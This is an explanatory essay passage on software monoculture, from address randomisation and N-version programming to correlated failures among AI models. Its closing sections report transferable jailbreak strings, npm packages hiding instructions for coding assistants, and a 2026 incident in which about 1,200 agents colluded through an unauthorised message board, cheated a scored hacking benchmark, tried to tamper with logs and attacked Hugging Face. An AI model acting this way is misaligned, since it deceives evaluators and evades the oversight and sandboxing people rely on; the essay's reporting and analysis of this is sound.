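If few alternatives exist, another approach, called artificial diversity, is to automatically vary copies of the same program. Stephanie Forrest, a computer scientist at the University of New Mexico, and her colleagues proposed this in 1997, and she later spoke at the Air Force workshop.

The most successful kind changes where things are in memory. A typical buffer overflow, such as the Morris worm's attack on finger, works only if the attacker knows the address of the malicious instructions. When every copy of a program uses memory in the same way, an address that works on one machine works on all of them. If the layout is random, the attacker has to guess, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program.

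With 256 possible layouts, each attempt has a 1 in 256 chance of success, which divides a worm's *K* by 256. Code Red's early doubling time would have risen from 23 minutes to about four days, and there would have been about 255 crashes for every infection, which few administrators would have overlooked.

Microsoft announced in March 2006 that Windows Vista would use this method (eWeek, *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, 2006). All the major operating systems now use it. In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) concluded that a monoculture combined with automatic diversity is "a very sensible defense".

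The protection depends on chance, however, and when it works it turns a break-in into a crash, which does little to help a service that must stay on. Attackers can also learn the layout from information a program leaks. Windows 7 randomised its memory, yet EternalBlue worked on it because parts of the system's core stayed in predictable places.

Most of the recent large incidents did not depend on guessing an address at all:

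| Incident | Cause | Would random memory layouts have helped? | Would a different product have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red and Slammer | Buffer overflow | Probably a great deal | Yes |
| Heartbleed | Server sent out its own memory | No | Yes |
| Log4Shell | A feature that ran code from strangers | No | Yes |
| NotPetya within Maersk | Stolen passwords | Very little | Yes, on machines without Windows |
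| SolarWinds | Tampered update | No | Yes, for most victims |
| CrowdStrike | Faulty update | No | Yes |
| Jaguar Land Rover's suppliers | Their customer stopped buying | No | No |

Random layouts only change details that programmers do not care about. Every copy still does the same thing, so if the program's intended behaviour is wrong, all the copies are wrong. Protecting against that requires programs written by different people, and even those may share mistakes.

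### Who pays for the shared risk

Companies kept standardising after 2003, and individually they had good reason to. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, uses the term "monoculture penalty" for the extra risk that comes with a popular product. Each new user bears some of that penalty but also raises it for everyone else.

Suppose 100 firms each choose between a common program and rarer ones that attackers ignore. The common program saves a firm $120,000 a year, but each user adds $1,000 to every user's expected annual losses, including its own. If 99 firms already use it, the last firm would save $120,000 and expect to lose $100,000, so it joins. Its decision costs the other 99 firms a combined $99,000 a year. With all 100 firms on the common program, their combined gain is $2 million a year. If only 60 used it, the combined gain would be $3.6 million.

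A new user can also help the others, for example by exchanging files with them easily or by reporting a flaw before attackers find it. If those benefits were worth more than $1,000 a year to each existing user, it would be best for every firm to use the same program. Geer and colleagues did not measure these benefits or the harm a new user does to the others.

Even when a program's popularity doesn't raise the average loss, it can make many firms' losses happen at once, which also costs money. Suppose an insurer covers 400 firms, each with a 5% chance a year of a $1 million loss. The average bill is $20 million a year. If the losses are independent, $35 million will cover almost any year. If all 400 firms run the same program and fail together, the average is still $20 million, but one year in 20 the bill is $400 million. The insurer must then have another $365 million available. If that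 costs 5% a year, it adds about $46,000 to each firm's premium, on top of the $50,000 that covers its average loss.

In principle, an insurer could encourage firms to use less common software by charging them lower premiums. Geer and colleagues wanted prices to work this way, with Microsoft bearing the cost where it had locked customers in. But an insurer has to know what software its customers depend on, including hidden components, and few owners could find even their own copies of Log4j. Insurance also covers only part of the damage, as it did in the CrowdStrike outage.

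The supplier of the faulty product pays even less. Schneier and Raghavan (2024), in *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness*, argue that careful, slow releases cost a company money now, while others bear most of the cost of a failure. CrowdStrike, for example, offered its customers small credits.

### The argument after the CrowdStrike outage

The 2003 argument resurfaced within days of the outage. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, wrote that such incidents show "how concentration can create fragile systems". In *It Is Time to Act*, Geer (2024) repeated his conclusion that governments can no longer separate security policy from competition policy. EFF blamed decades of weak antitrust enforcement and asked regulators to act against practices that make it hard to change suppliers.

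In ProMarket, the policy researcher Roslyn Layton defended large suppliers, arguing that concentration protects customers from attacks every day because a big security company can track government-backed hackers in ways its customers cannot. She also argued that more vendors could mean more failures. She thought the market was already correcting itself, since CrowdStrike's share price had fallen by a quarter and the company had promised changes.

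Her argument about scale has a technical basis. In *Application Communities*, Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed that identical copies of a program should watch for attacks together and warn one another, which would make their sameness an advantage. CrowdStrike does something similar with its pattern files, which it uses to protect all its customers based on what it learns about attackers. The fault of 19 July 2024 reached customers through the same channel.

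Layton also relied on Birman and Schneider, but they had studied identical desktops configured by experts inside one organisation, not a market with a few big suppliers. They also warned that a monoculture makes programming errors more dangerous. A falling share price does not compensate the airlines and hospitals that lost service. CrowdStrike introduced staged releases for its pattern files, which supports Layton's view that companies learn, but only after the crash.

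The critics' remedy also has a problem. The New Republic reports that CrowdStrike had only 18.5% of the market for this kind of security software in 2023, far below the 50% limit proposed in 2003, and antitrust law rarely treats a company with that share as a monopoly. The concentration of its customers in particular industries and the affected machines' shared reliance on Windows mattered more than its market share. A limit like the one Geer and colleagues proposed might have kept more airlines flying, but only if it had covered the security software used in each industry or reduced that industry's use of Windows.

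Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity adviser, told The New Republic that individual companies cannot resist the economic advantages of standardising. He suggested that governments set minimum standards for compatibility, divide systems by region and require them to keep working in a reduced form when a part fails. These measures limit how far a failure spreads without requiring a second version of the software.

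Staged releases also create diversity, because for a few hours some machines run the new file while others run the old one. This costs much less than a second product. A staged release would have contained the CrowdStrike crash but not the SolarWinds back door, which went unnoticed for months.

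## N-version programming and whether separate programs fail separately

In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program to the same requirements. The system runs every version on each input and acts on the answer that most of them give. This diversity within a single system is meant to guard against mistakes that random memory layouts cannot remove.

Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), began developing N-version programming in 1975. Hardware engineers already ran several copies of a circuit and took a majority vote of their outputs. Copies of a program all share its bugs, so Avizienis wanted a separate team to write each version. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, traces the idea to an 1834 article by Dionysius Lardner, who recommended giving the same calculation to "separate and independent computers",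 who were then people.

### What a majority vote gains

Suppose that each of three versions fails on a share *p* of inputs, and that a failure in one says nothing about the others. The vote fails if at least two versions fail. For any particular pair, the chance that both fail while the third works is *p*²(1 − *p*). There are three such pairs, and the chance that all three versions fail is *p*³, so the total is

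3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

If three versions each fail independently 1% of the time, a majority vote among them fails about 0.03% of the time. With five versions, the vote fails about 0.001% of the time. But if all the versions fail on the same inputs, the vote still fails 1% of the time, and the extra programs add cost without reducing failures.

Avizienis's "fundamental conjecture" was that separate work would greatly reduce the chance of identical faults, and he designed rules to make it true. The rules forbid teams to talk to one another. Teams send questions in writing to a coordinating team, which keeps the messages so that investigators can later look for a "fault leak" between teams. The specification defines what the program must do but not how, and it can require each team to use a different language, algorithm or set of tools.

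Some real systems used only two versions, so they could detect a disagreement but not determine which version was right. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), describe one on the Airbus A310. Two programs on different microprocessors controlled the wing slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected after a short delay and the crew used backup procedures. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red when they disagreed. Avizienis also lists the flight control computers of the Boeing 737-300 and systems for monitoring nuclear reactors.

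### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, suspected that programmers working separately would still make the same mistakes. They asked 27 students, nine at Virginia and 18 at Irvine, to each write the same program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program read a set of radar points, checked 15 conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor.

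The students worked alone, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more random inputs. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from the corresponding output of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 0.07% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. Three or more programs failed on 704 of those inputs, compared with less than one expected under independence. Eight programs failed together on two inputs.

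The common faults analysed so far all involved programs from both universities, so similar teaching does not explain them. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is equivalent in exact arithmetic, but rounding changed the results in borderline cases. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 0° or 180°, but other programmers checked for only one of these. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

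### The argument over the experiment

Avizienis and three of his former students replied that the experiment had not tested N-version programming as he defined it. They called the programming process casual, the 200 acceptance tests too few and the problem too small. The experiment's specification was six pages long, compared with 64 in a later UCLA study that produced six programs in six languages. Programmers in that study removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

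In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were more reliable than those in any UCLA study with published failure rates. They also argued that counting identical faults cannot show whether programs fail separately, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA study did not test for that. Its long specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which may have reduced the programs' diversity.

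One disagreement was about what counts as a failure. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, said that a vote gives a wrong result only if most versions make the same error, because otherwise the system can detect the disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has failed too. Who is right depends on the system. If a signalling system gives no answer, the train can wait at a red signal, but an anti-missile system that gives no answer lets the missile through.

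A later NASA study of 20 programs from four universities also found that failures were not independent. It is good evidence against the critics because it used a method close to UCLA's and one of them, John Kelly, took part. All these studies used students and small programs, however, so they are weaker evidence about large commercial systems.

Voting still greatly reduced failures. In the 1986 experiment, three-way votes failed on about 0.004% of inputs, one-eighteenth of the rate for a single program. In the NASA study, they cut the failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%. But the 1986 rate for three-way votes was nearly 40 times the roughly 0.0001% expected if the programs had failed independently.

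Errors of that size are serious in aircraft, where American rules allow a critical system about one failure per billion hours. Testing one system for a billion hours would take 114,000 years. If two programs failed independently, their failure rates could be multiplied, so two programs that each failed once in 50,000 hours would fail together once in 2.5 billion hours and meet the target. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such low failure rates.

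### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why separate work need not lead to separate failures. They imagined all the programmers who might write a program and let *θ*(*x*) be the share of them whose program would fail on input *x*. If two programmers come from this group at random, the chance that both of their programs fail on *x* is *θ*(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

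P(both fail) = E[*θ*²] = E[*θ*]² + Var(*θ*)

E[*θ*] is the average failure rate of one program, so two programs that failed independently would fail together at a rate of E[*θ*]². Var(*θ*) measures how much difficulty differs from input to input, and it is positive unless every input is equally hard. Two programs will therefore fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if their programmers never communicate.

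The size of the effect depends on how concentrated the difficulty is. In each row of this example, a single program fails on 1% of inputs on average:

| Share of inputs that are hard | Share of programs that fail on each hard input | Two programs fail together | A three-way vote fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.28% |
| 2% | 50% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 1.25% | 80% | 0.8% | 1.12% |

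Voting has no benefit in the third row. In the last row it makes results worse, because most programs get the hard inputs wrong and outvote the few that get them right. Adding more versions would make the results in that row even worse.

The formula assumes that both programmers come from the same group. If they use different methods, inputs that are hard for one may be easy for the other. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives the general version, which replaces the variance with a covariance, a measure of how far the same inputs are hard for both. The covariance can be negative, in which case the two programs would fail together less often than independent ones. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that deliberately different methods could in principle achieve this.

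### The same test with AI coding agents

Few projects could afford to write the same program several times until AI coding agents such as Claude Code made it cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five coding tools, which used 23 models between them. Each combination of tool and model made one attempt at the program in each of Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts. Of these, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

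| Per million inputs | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Average failures of one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 126 | 115 |
| Average failures of a three-way vote | about 40 | 131 |
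| The same, if failures were independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

The agents' programs failed less often than the students', but voting reduced their failures only threefold, apparently because a large group of the programs made the same mistake. In each of the three languages, two or more programs failed together on exactly 419 inputs. The worst of the 17,296 possible three-program votes also failed on 419. These counts are consistent with 18 programs failing on the same 419 inputs. A vote fails on those inputs whenever at least two of its three programs belong to that group, as in 31% of the possible combinations.

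The most common mistake was in the two of the 15 conditions that ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs worked out the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a long, thin triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits the circle mistake less well than it fits another error, where the specification did not make clear which of two equivalent angles to compare.

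Ron and colleagues conclude that voting is useful even though the failures are correlated. Their data support this mainly as protection against choosing a bad program. More than half of the programs never failed, so voting could not have improved on them, but nobody knew beforehand which ones those were. The worst vote failed on 419 inputs, compared with 10,469 for the worst program. The experiment covers only one problem, and the 1986 specification has been public for decades, so it may have been in the models' training data. Each combination produced only one program per language, and a second attempt might have given different failure counts.

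Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used many more problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They asked twelve models to solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of instruction. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then took majority votes among groups of three or five of the remaining programs.

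Reliability here is the share of cases in which a program, or a vote among programs, passes every test for a problem. It rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. The five-way vote achieved only 44% of the gain expected if the programs failed independently, which implies that independent programs would have reached about 0.95. When all five programs came from the same model, the vote achieved 24% of the expected gain. Mixing languages helped a little, and varying the instructions made almost no difference.

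The choice of models mattered much more. Five-way votes that combined GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair whose failures overlapped least, captured 69% of the possible gain. Votes between two weak models, Ministral 3 and the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder, scored below the average of their members. No combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which scored 0.98 alone. The strongest pair, which included it, scored 0.97.

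Programs that fail in different ways can also share the same underlying mistake. Nogueira and colleagues examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of using a grid's overall dimensions and ignoring how the values were arranged on it. The study left out the largest models, which may make fewer mistakes, and its short contest problems are unlike most commercial software. Nogueira and colleagues argue that with longer, vaguer specifications, programs would be even less likely to fail independently.

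### Different vendors can share failures

The experiments show that a buyer cannot assume products have independent flaws just because they come from different companies. The example of 1,000 machines was based on independent flaws.

If two suppliers' products each have a 10% chance of a fatal flaw in a given year, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is 1%. If half of each product's risk comes from a component they share, that chance rises to about 5.3%, which is about five times as high but still about half the risk of a complete failure with a single product. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini similarly find clear evidence that separately written programs offer some gain over a single version, but no agreement on its size.

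Companies that build software with AI have another shared dependence to check, because they may use the same model, or models trained on much of the same public code. Ghanem points out that under IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking software, a reviewer counts as independent if its organisation is technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Two companies can meet that test and still share this dependence.

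Ghanem proposes measuring the dependence directly. Suppose one model leaves a flaw in 10% of its programs, and a second model, used as a reviewer, misses 20% of flaws that someone else planted. If the two fail independently, 2% of programs will pass review with a flaw. If 6% do, the pair fails together three times as often as independence predicts, even if the models come from different vendors. Ghanem says nobody has yet tested directly whether AI systems that write, defend and test software fail together.

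Tests on random inputs can also understate the danger from an attacker. The shared mistakes of the 18 programs affected only about one random input in 2,400, but an attacker who knew about them could send only the inputs that trigger them. A buyer worried about attacks should therefore test competing products on the inputs most likely to cause failures, such as extreme values and borderline cases, and count how often the products fail together.

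## Shared dependence on a few AI models

Competing products can also make the same mistakes because they use the same AI model underneath. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for a large AI model that one developer trains on broad data and others adapt to many tasks. By 2021 almost every leading language-processing system was adapted from one of a few models, such as Google's BERT. Bommasani and colleagues called this convergence homogenisation and warned that it creates "single points of failure", because each product inherits the defects of the model beneath it.

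A foundation model resembles a widely used operating system. It can also resemble a supplier such as CrowdStrike, because many products send each request over the internet to the model's developer. These products stop working if the developer's service fails, and they change when the developer changes the model. Like Log4j, a model can also be an indirect dependency.

Flaws are harder to find in an AI model than in software that programmers write line by line, because the model's abilities come out of its training without anyone specifying them. Bommasani and colleagues argued that relying so heavily on a few models was risky because nobody understood well when they would fail.

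### How concentrated the models are

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a small number of models support applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, with billions of users in total. Developers in the United States made 64.5% of 2024's notable models, and Chinese developers made 24.2%. These shares don't measure how much people use each model. The same report warns that developers and regulators struggle to track all the applications that rely on a given model, which also makes usage shares hard to compile.

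Product sales can hide how many customers depend on the same AI model. Suppose 20 companies each supply 5% of hospitals with note-taking software, and 14 of the companies use the same model. A flaw in that model could reach 70% of the hospitals, even though the market looks competitive.

The economics favour a few large developers. Training a leading model is expensive but copying it costs almost nothing, so a developer can spread the training cost over millions of copies, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) argued that the market would not deal with the resulting systemic risk by itself and that regulators would have to address it.

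### When a better shared tool leaves everyone worse off

Monoculture can do harm even when no system fails. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* for firms that use the same algorithm to rank job applicants.

Two firms each want to hire one person. Three people apply, of whom two are equally good and one is weak. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest person on its list who is still available. A firm can have its own assessor draw up the list, independently of the other firm, or buy a list from a vendor that sells the same one to everybody. The lists place the weak applicant as follows:

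| Place on the list | Own assessor | Shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 0% |
| Second | 40% | 56% |
| Third | 40% | 44% |

The algorithm is more accurate. It never puts the weak applicant first, and it puts them last more often than an assessor does.

If both firms use their own assessors, the first to choose hires the weak applicant 20% of the time. In the other 80% of cases, the second firm chooses between the weak applicant and the remaining good one. It hires the weak applicant if its assessor ranked them first (20%) or second behind the person already hired (half of 40%), a total chance of 40%. The chance that one of the firms hires the weak applicant is therefore 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 52%.

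If both use the algorithm, the first firm always hires a good applicant, but the second has to take the next name on the same list, which is the weak applicant 56% of the time. Both firms would still choose the algorithm. Since each firm is equally likely to choose first, its chance of ending up with the weak applicant is:

| | Rival uses its own assessor | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
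| Firm uses its own assessor | 26% | 30% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 11% | 28% |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms adopt it, and each firm's chance of a bad hire rises from 26% to 28%. When the firms share a list, the one that chooses second loses the fresh opinion of the remaining applicants that its own assessor would have given.

The result depends on how much better the algorithm is. If it put the weak applicant second less than 52% of the time, sharing it would help both firms. If it did so more than 60% of the time, a firm whose rival used the algorithm would do better with its own assessor. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under several standard models of ranking errors, a harmful range like the one between 52% and 60% exists for any level of human accuracy. In other models, sharing makes no difference or helps.

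The calculated losses are small. In a case with three firms and four candidates, the average value of a hire fell from about 0.552 to 0.551 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another case, the total loss was about 4%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated the greatest possible loss in a related hiring market and concluded that monoculture there did not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare.

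Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated a hiring market with real résumés and job descriptions and 20 language models. When all the firms used the same randomly chosen model, they were less likely to hire the best applicants than when they used different models. But firms did best when each used a recent model. The recent models' scores were more alike than those of a random selection of models, but their higher accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

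When firms shared one model, the applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better, because all the firms wanted the same people and those people could choose. But more applicants got no interview at all. If each of 20 firms interviewed a random quarter of the applicants, only about 0.3% would miss out everywhere. With the language models, about 20% did, though some of them were probably unsuitable for the job. If all 20 firms used the same model for the same job, 75% would miss out. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls this pattern outcome homogenisation and tests whether sharing data or a foundation model makes it worse.

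### The same error in many products

A large incident, unlike a slightly worse hiring market, requires a failure that affects many users at about the same time. Shared models could cause this in four ways: the same error could appear in many products, one provider could have an outage or release a bad update, one attack could work on many models, or many copies of a model could act alike.

Products that use the same model will often make the same errors. Kim and colleagues tested whether models from different companies do too, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests. On one, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On the other, with 349 models and more answers to choose from, the figures were 42% and 13%.

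Better models made more similar errors. On the smaller leaderboard, a pair's agreement was about 2 percentage points higher if the models had the same developer, and about 13 points higher if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the larger leaderboard, the increases were about 7 and 5 points, respectively. A company that uses the two best models may therefore see fewer errors in total, but a larger share of them will get past both.

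Different brand names do not guarantee different models. Google's Text Unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The figure for two of Meta's Llama models, one derived from the other, was 97%. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the Google and Writer models. A customer who used one as a backup for the other would have gained almost nothing.

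Many of those models are now old. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6, to find a way to predict which would fail together. They had each model answer 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the answers with a program that shrinks files by finding repeated patterns. If two models' answers shrink much more together than separately, the models share writing patterns. Tieman and Markou then compared the models' wrong answers on ten unrelated tests.

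Pairs of models with less similar writing patterns shared fewer errors on all ten tests, after allowing for the models' accuracy and how similar their answers were in meaning. The link was weak, with an average correlation of −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), and on six of the ten tests the result was too uncertain to rule out zero. But on a scale where 0 means no more shared errors than chance and 1 is the maximum, the most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the most different 0.086. Choosing models that write differently could therefore roughly halve the shared errors beyond chance, but would not eliminate them.

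Shared errors also weaken the defence of asking several models and taking the majority answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested this with 15 models. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so they often outvoted the others. Votes among programs written by coding agents had a similar weakness.

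Having one model check another doesn't help much either. When Kim and colleagues used a model to grade other models' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was strongest for models from the same company.

Training several models on the same data limits how different they can be. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) gives the example of a small group of qualified people who are missing from the data by chance. If one person in 1,000 belongs to the group and the data cover 1,000 people chosen at random, the chance that the group is missing is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Every model trained on data without the group may reject its members. With data on 5,000 people, the chance that the group is missing falls to about 0.7%. But if a model fails because of random choices made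 during training, training it again on the same data can help.

All this evidence comes from tests, simulations and theory. It shows that the same error could reach many products, but not how much damage it would do.

### How much of the agreement comes from hard questions

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise a serious objection to the comparison with chance. Two models can fail together simply because some questions are harder than others, an effect that Eckhardt and Lee also described in separately written programs.

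If two models each get 70% of the questions on a test right and their errors are independent, both will be right on 49% of questions and both wrong on 9%, so their results will match on 58%. If half of the questions are easy and half are hard, and each model gets 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones right, each still scores 70%. But even if their errors are independent within each half, their results will match on 70.5% of questions, and both will be wrong on 15% instead of 9%. Someone who estimated the expected agreement from the overall scores alone would conclude that the models had something in common.

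Jo and colleagues reanalysed data from the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. They estimated each question's difficulty with a method that psychologists use for exams, then measured how much agreement between models remained after accounting for difficulty. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

However, this does not prove that the models are independent. The method has to estimate a question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models make the same mistake because they learned from the same source, the method will attribute the mistake to the question's difficulty. Monoculture therefore becomes harder to measure as it gets stronger. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have a lot in common, the models seemed unrelated. Their similarity appeared only in comparison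 with other companies' models.

Tieman and Markou's analysis accounts for part of the problem by using the other 36 models to estimate how strongly each question attracts the same wrong answer. But it uses two models' overall error rates to predict how often both will be wrong on the same question, so differences in question difficulty could still explain some of the excess.

This dispute matters to researchers who want to know whether shared training data cause models to fail together, because they have to separate that effect from the effect of hard questions. A hospital that uses one model to check another does not need to separate them, because a failure of both models harms the patient whatever the cause.

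### Whether shared errors reach people

Shared errors do little damage if people do not act on them. Spiro (2026) studied this in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, using the forecasting website Metaculus. Three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast 568 yes-or-no questions that had already been settled. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77. If their errors were equally large, averaging the three forecasts would be about as good as averaging 1.2 independent ones.

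The correlation between the models' errors comes partly from how it is measured. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which counts as 0 or 1. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, even if they worked independently. The models' correlation is still well above the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for people, though the comparison holds only if both were measured in the same way.

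Spiro then looked at 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. After the launch, people's forecasts moved towards the models' predictions. But they also moved towards the actual outcomes, and once Spiro allowed for this, he found no significant effect from the models (p = 0.36).

This is weak evidence that people are immune. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after 1 February 2023, which gave people only a few months to change their habits. It also used later models that the forecasters could not have consulted. Metaculus forecasters were much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them. People who rely on an AI model for advice they cannot check might behave very differently.

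### An outage or a bad update at one provider

On 11 December 2024, ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services failed or slowed badly for more than four hours. OpenAI had installed new monitoring software, which overloaded the systems that manage its servers. Engineers needed those systems to remove the software, much as Facebook's engineers in 2021 needed the failed network to repair it. Any product that depended on OpenAI's models and had no alternative stopped working too.

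Forscey and colleagues would call such an outage a chain reaction. A customer can prepare for it by arranging to switch to another provider, since even a second model that makes the same mistakes is better than none. But if thousands of customers switched at once, the second provider might not have enough computers to serve them all.

A bad model update is harder to notice than a crash because the service keeps running. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of the model behind ChatGPT that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. A crash like CrowdStrike's shows up within minutes, but a change in the quality of answers may take days to detect, and it may be impossible to find everyone who acted on a bad answer.

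The same case supports sharing a model, because OpenAI could withdraw the update without any action by users, whereas thousands of organisations had to find and replace their own copies of Log4j. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2021 that an improvement to a foundation model could immediately benefit everything that used it.

A flaw in an AI model can be harder to fix than one in ordinary software. A programmer can often fix a flaw like Heartbleed by adding a check in one place, but correcting a model's behaviour usually means more training. That can change its answers to unrelated questions, so a fix for one customer may cause problems for another. Developers also publish some models for anyone to download, and they cannot correct the copies that other people run. Staged releases would help with hosted models, as they did with CrowdStrike's pattern files, if the provider knows what to watch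 for.

### One attack that works on many models

An attacker could exploit sameness in two ways. They could corrupt a model's training data, a danger that *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* mentions, and so affect every product that uses the model. They could also find wording that makes many different models misbehave.

In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and other institutions showed that the same attack can work on several AI models. They used small, freely available models to find strings of odd-looking text that made the models answer harmful requests. The same strings often worked on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although the researchers could not see inside those models. They seldom worked on Anthropic's Claude. One possible reason for the difference is that the small models had learned partly from conversations with ChatGPT and so shared some of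 its weaknesses.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that separately developed models may share vulnerabilities because they process information in similar ways. Shared wrong answers on a test are only indirect evidence of shared vulnerabilities. An attack has to make a model do something useful to the attacker, and a model that is wrong about Colombian law may still ignore malicious instructions.

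The damage would also depend on the product. As with Log4Shell, attackers would probably have to adapt their methods to each one. An assistant that can read email and make payments could do much more harm than a chatbot that can only give a bad answer. The npm packages of February 2026 that hid instructions for several coding assistants were an early attempt at such an attack. There is evidence that these attacks can work, but none of the largest incidents since 1988 spread by deceiving AI models, so there is no evidence that they can cause harm on the scale of NotPetya.

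### Many copies acting alike

Companies increasingly use AI agents, programs in which a model carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term monoculture collapse for agents based on similar models failing in response to the same input. Hammond and colleagues likewise list correlated failures among the risks of systems with many agents. Even if each agent passes its tests alone, those tests do not show how a thousand of them will behave together.

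The clearest real case happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of automatically scored hacking exercises. Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI to find out what had happened and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

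About 1,200 agents were running in separate sandboxes, closed environments meant to isolate each one, but they worked together through an unauthorised message board. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, the agents developed a cheat for all the exercises within four hours. They then spent days looking for ways to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

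noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* quotes METR's figures that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes the investigators' conclusion that the main motive seemed to be learning how the scoring program worked.

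The agents' similarity does not fully explain this. They came from one developer and faced the same exercises and the same scoring program, but the message board also connected them. If each agent had a 1% chance of finding the cheat by itself, about 12 of 1,200 isolated agents would be expected to find it. The chance that at least one would find it is more than 99.99%, and with a message board, one agent's discovery is enough to give all of them the cheat. Discoveries could then spread as quickly as a worm, without each agent having to make the same choice independently.

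The agents did not all behave alike. About 500 did not join the attack, including one that concluded another agent had uploaded malicious files. METR found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, so the records are not completely reliable.

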